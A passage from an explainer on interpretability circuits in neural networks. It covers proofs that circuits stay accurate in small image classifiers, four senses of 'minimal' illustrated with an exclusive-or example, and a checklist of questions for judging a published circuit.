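The proved circuits needed only a few more parts than those from the ordinary search, but the ordinary search took less than a second. In a separate experiment, the team proved that circuits stay accurate when the removed parts take any values they could have on images in the region. This addresses the choice of replacement values more thoroughly than testing zeros and averages.

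The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The circuits' parts are neurons for the digit images and filters for the rest. A filter is a group of neurons that detects one pattern across an image. Even the largest circuits averaged only about 66 filters. The proofs don't cover images outside the chosen regions.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example has six units whose outputs are x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂.

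| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular unit breaks the circuit | units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of units breaks it | units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no correct circuit is smaller | unit 1 |

A search that removes one part at a time may stop at the second row, because units 2 and 3 cancel each other and are harmless to remove only together. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches the third row if adding parts to a correct circuit never breaks it. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this condition. For example, in the two-unit network with an added eraser, the first unit alone gives the reader p, but adding the second unit without the eraser gives it p + 0.6q. The condition does hold for certain combinations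 of Hadad and colleagues' two guarantees.

### Questions to ask about a published circuit

1. Did the researchers test the circuit on new inputs, and do they report how much the score varies between them?
2. What did they put in place of the removed parts, and does that choice fit the task they say they are explaining?
3. If the circuit consists of particular edges or token positions, did the test keep only those?
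4. Did they look for backups by removing parts of the circuit from the full model as well?
5. Does removing the circuit harm this task more than unrelated ones, and more than removing a random circuit of the same size?
6. Do repeated searches, or searches on other versions of the task, find circuits that can replace one another?
7. If the paper names an algorithm, did the researchers test a prediction that other plausible algorithms would get wrong?
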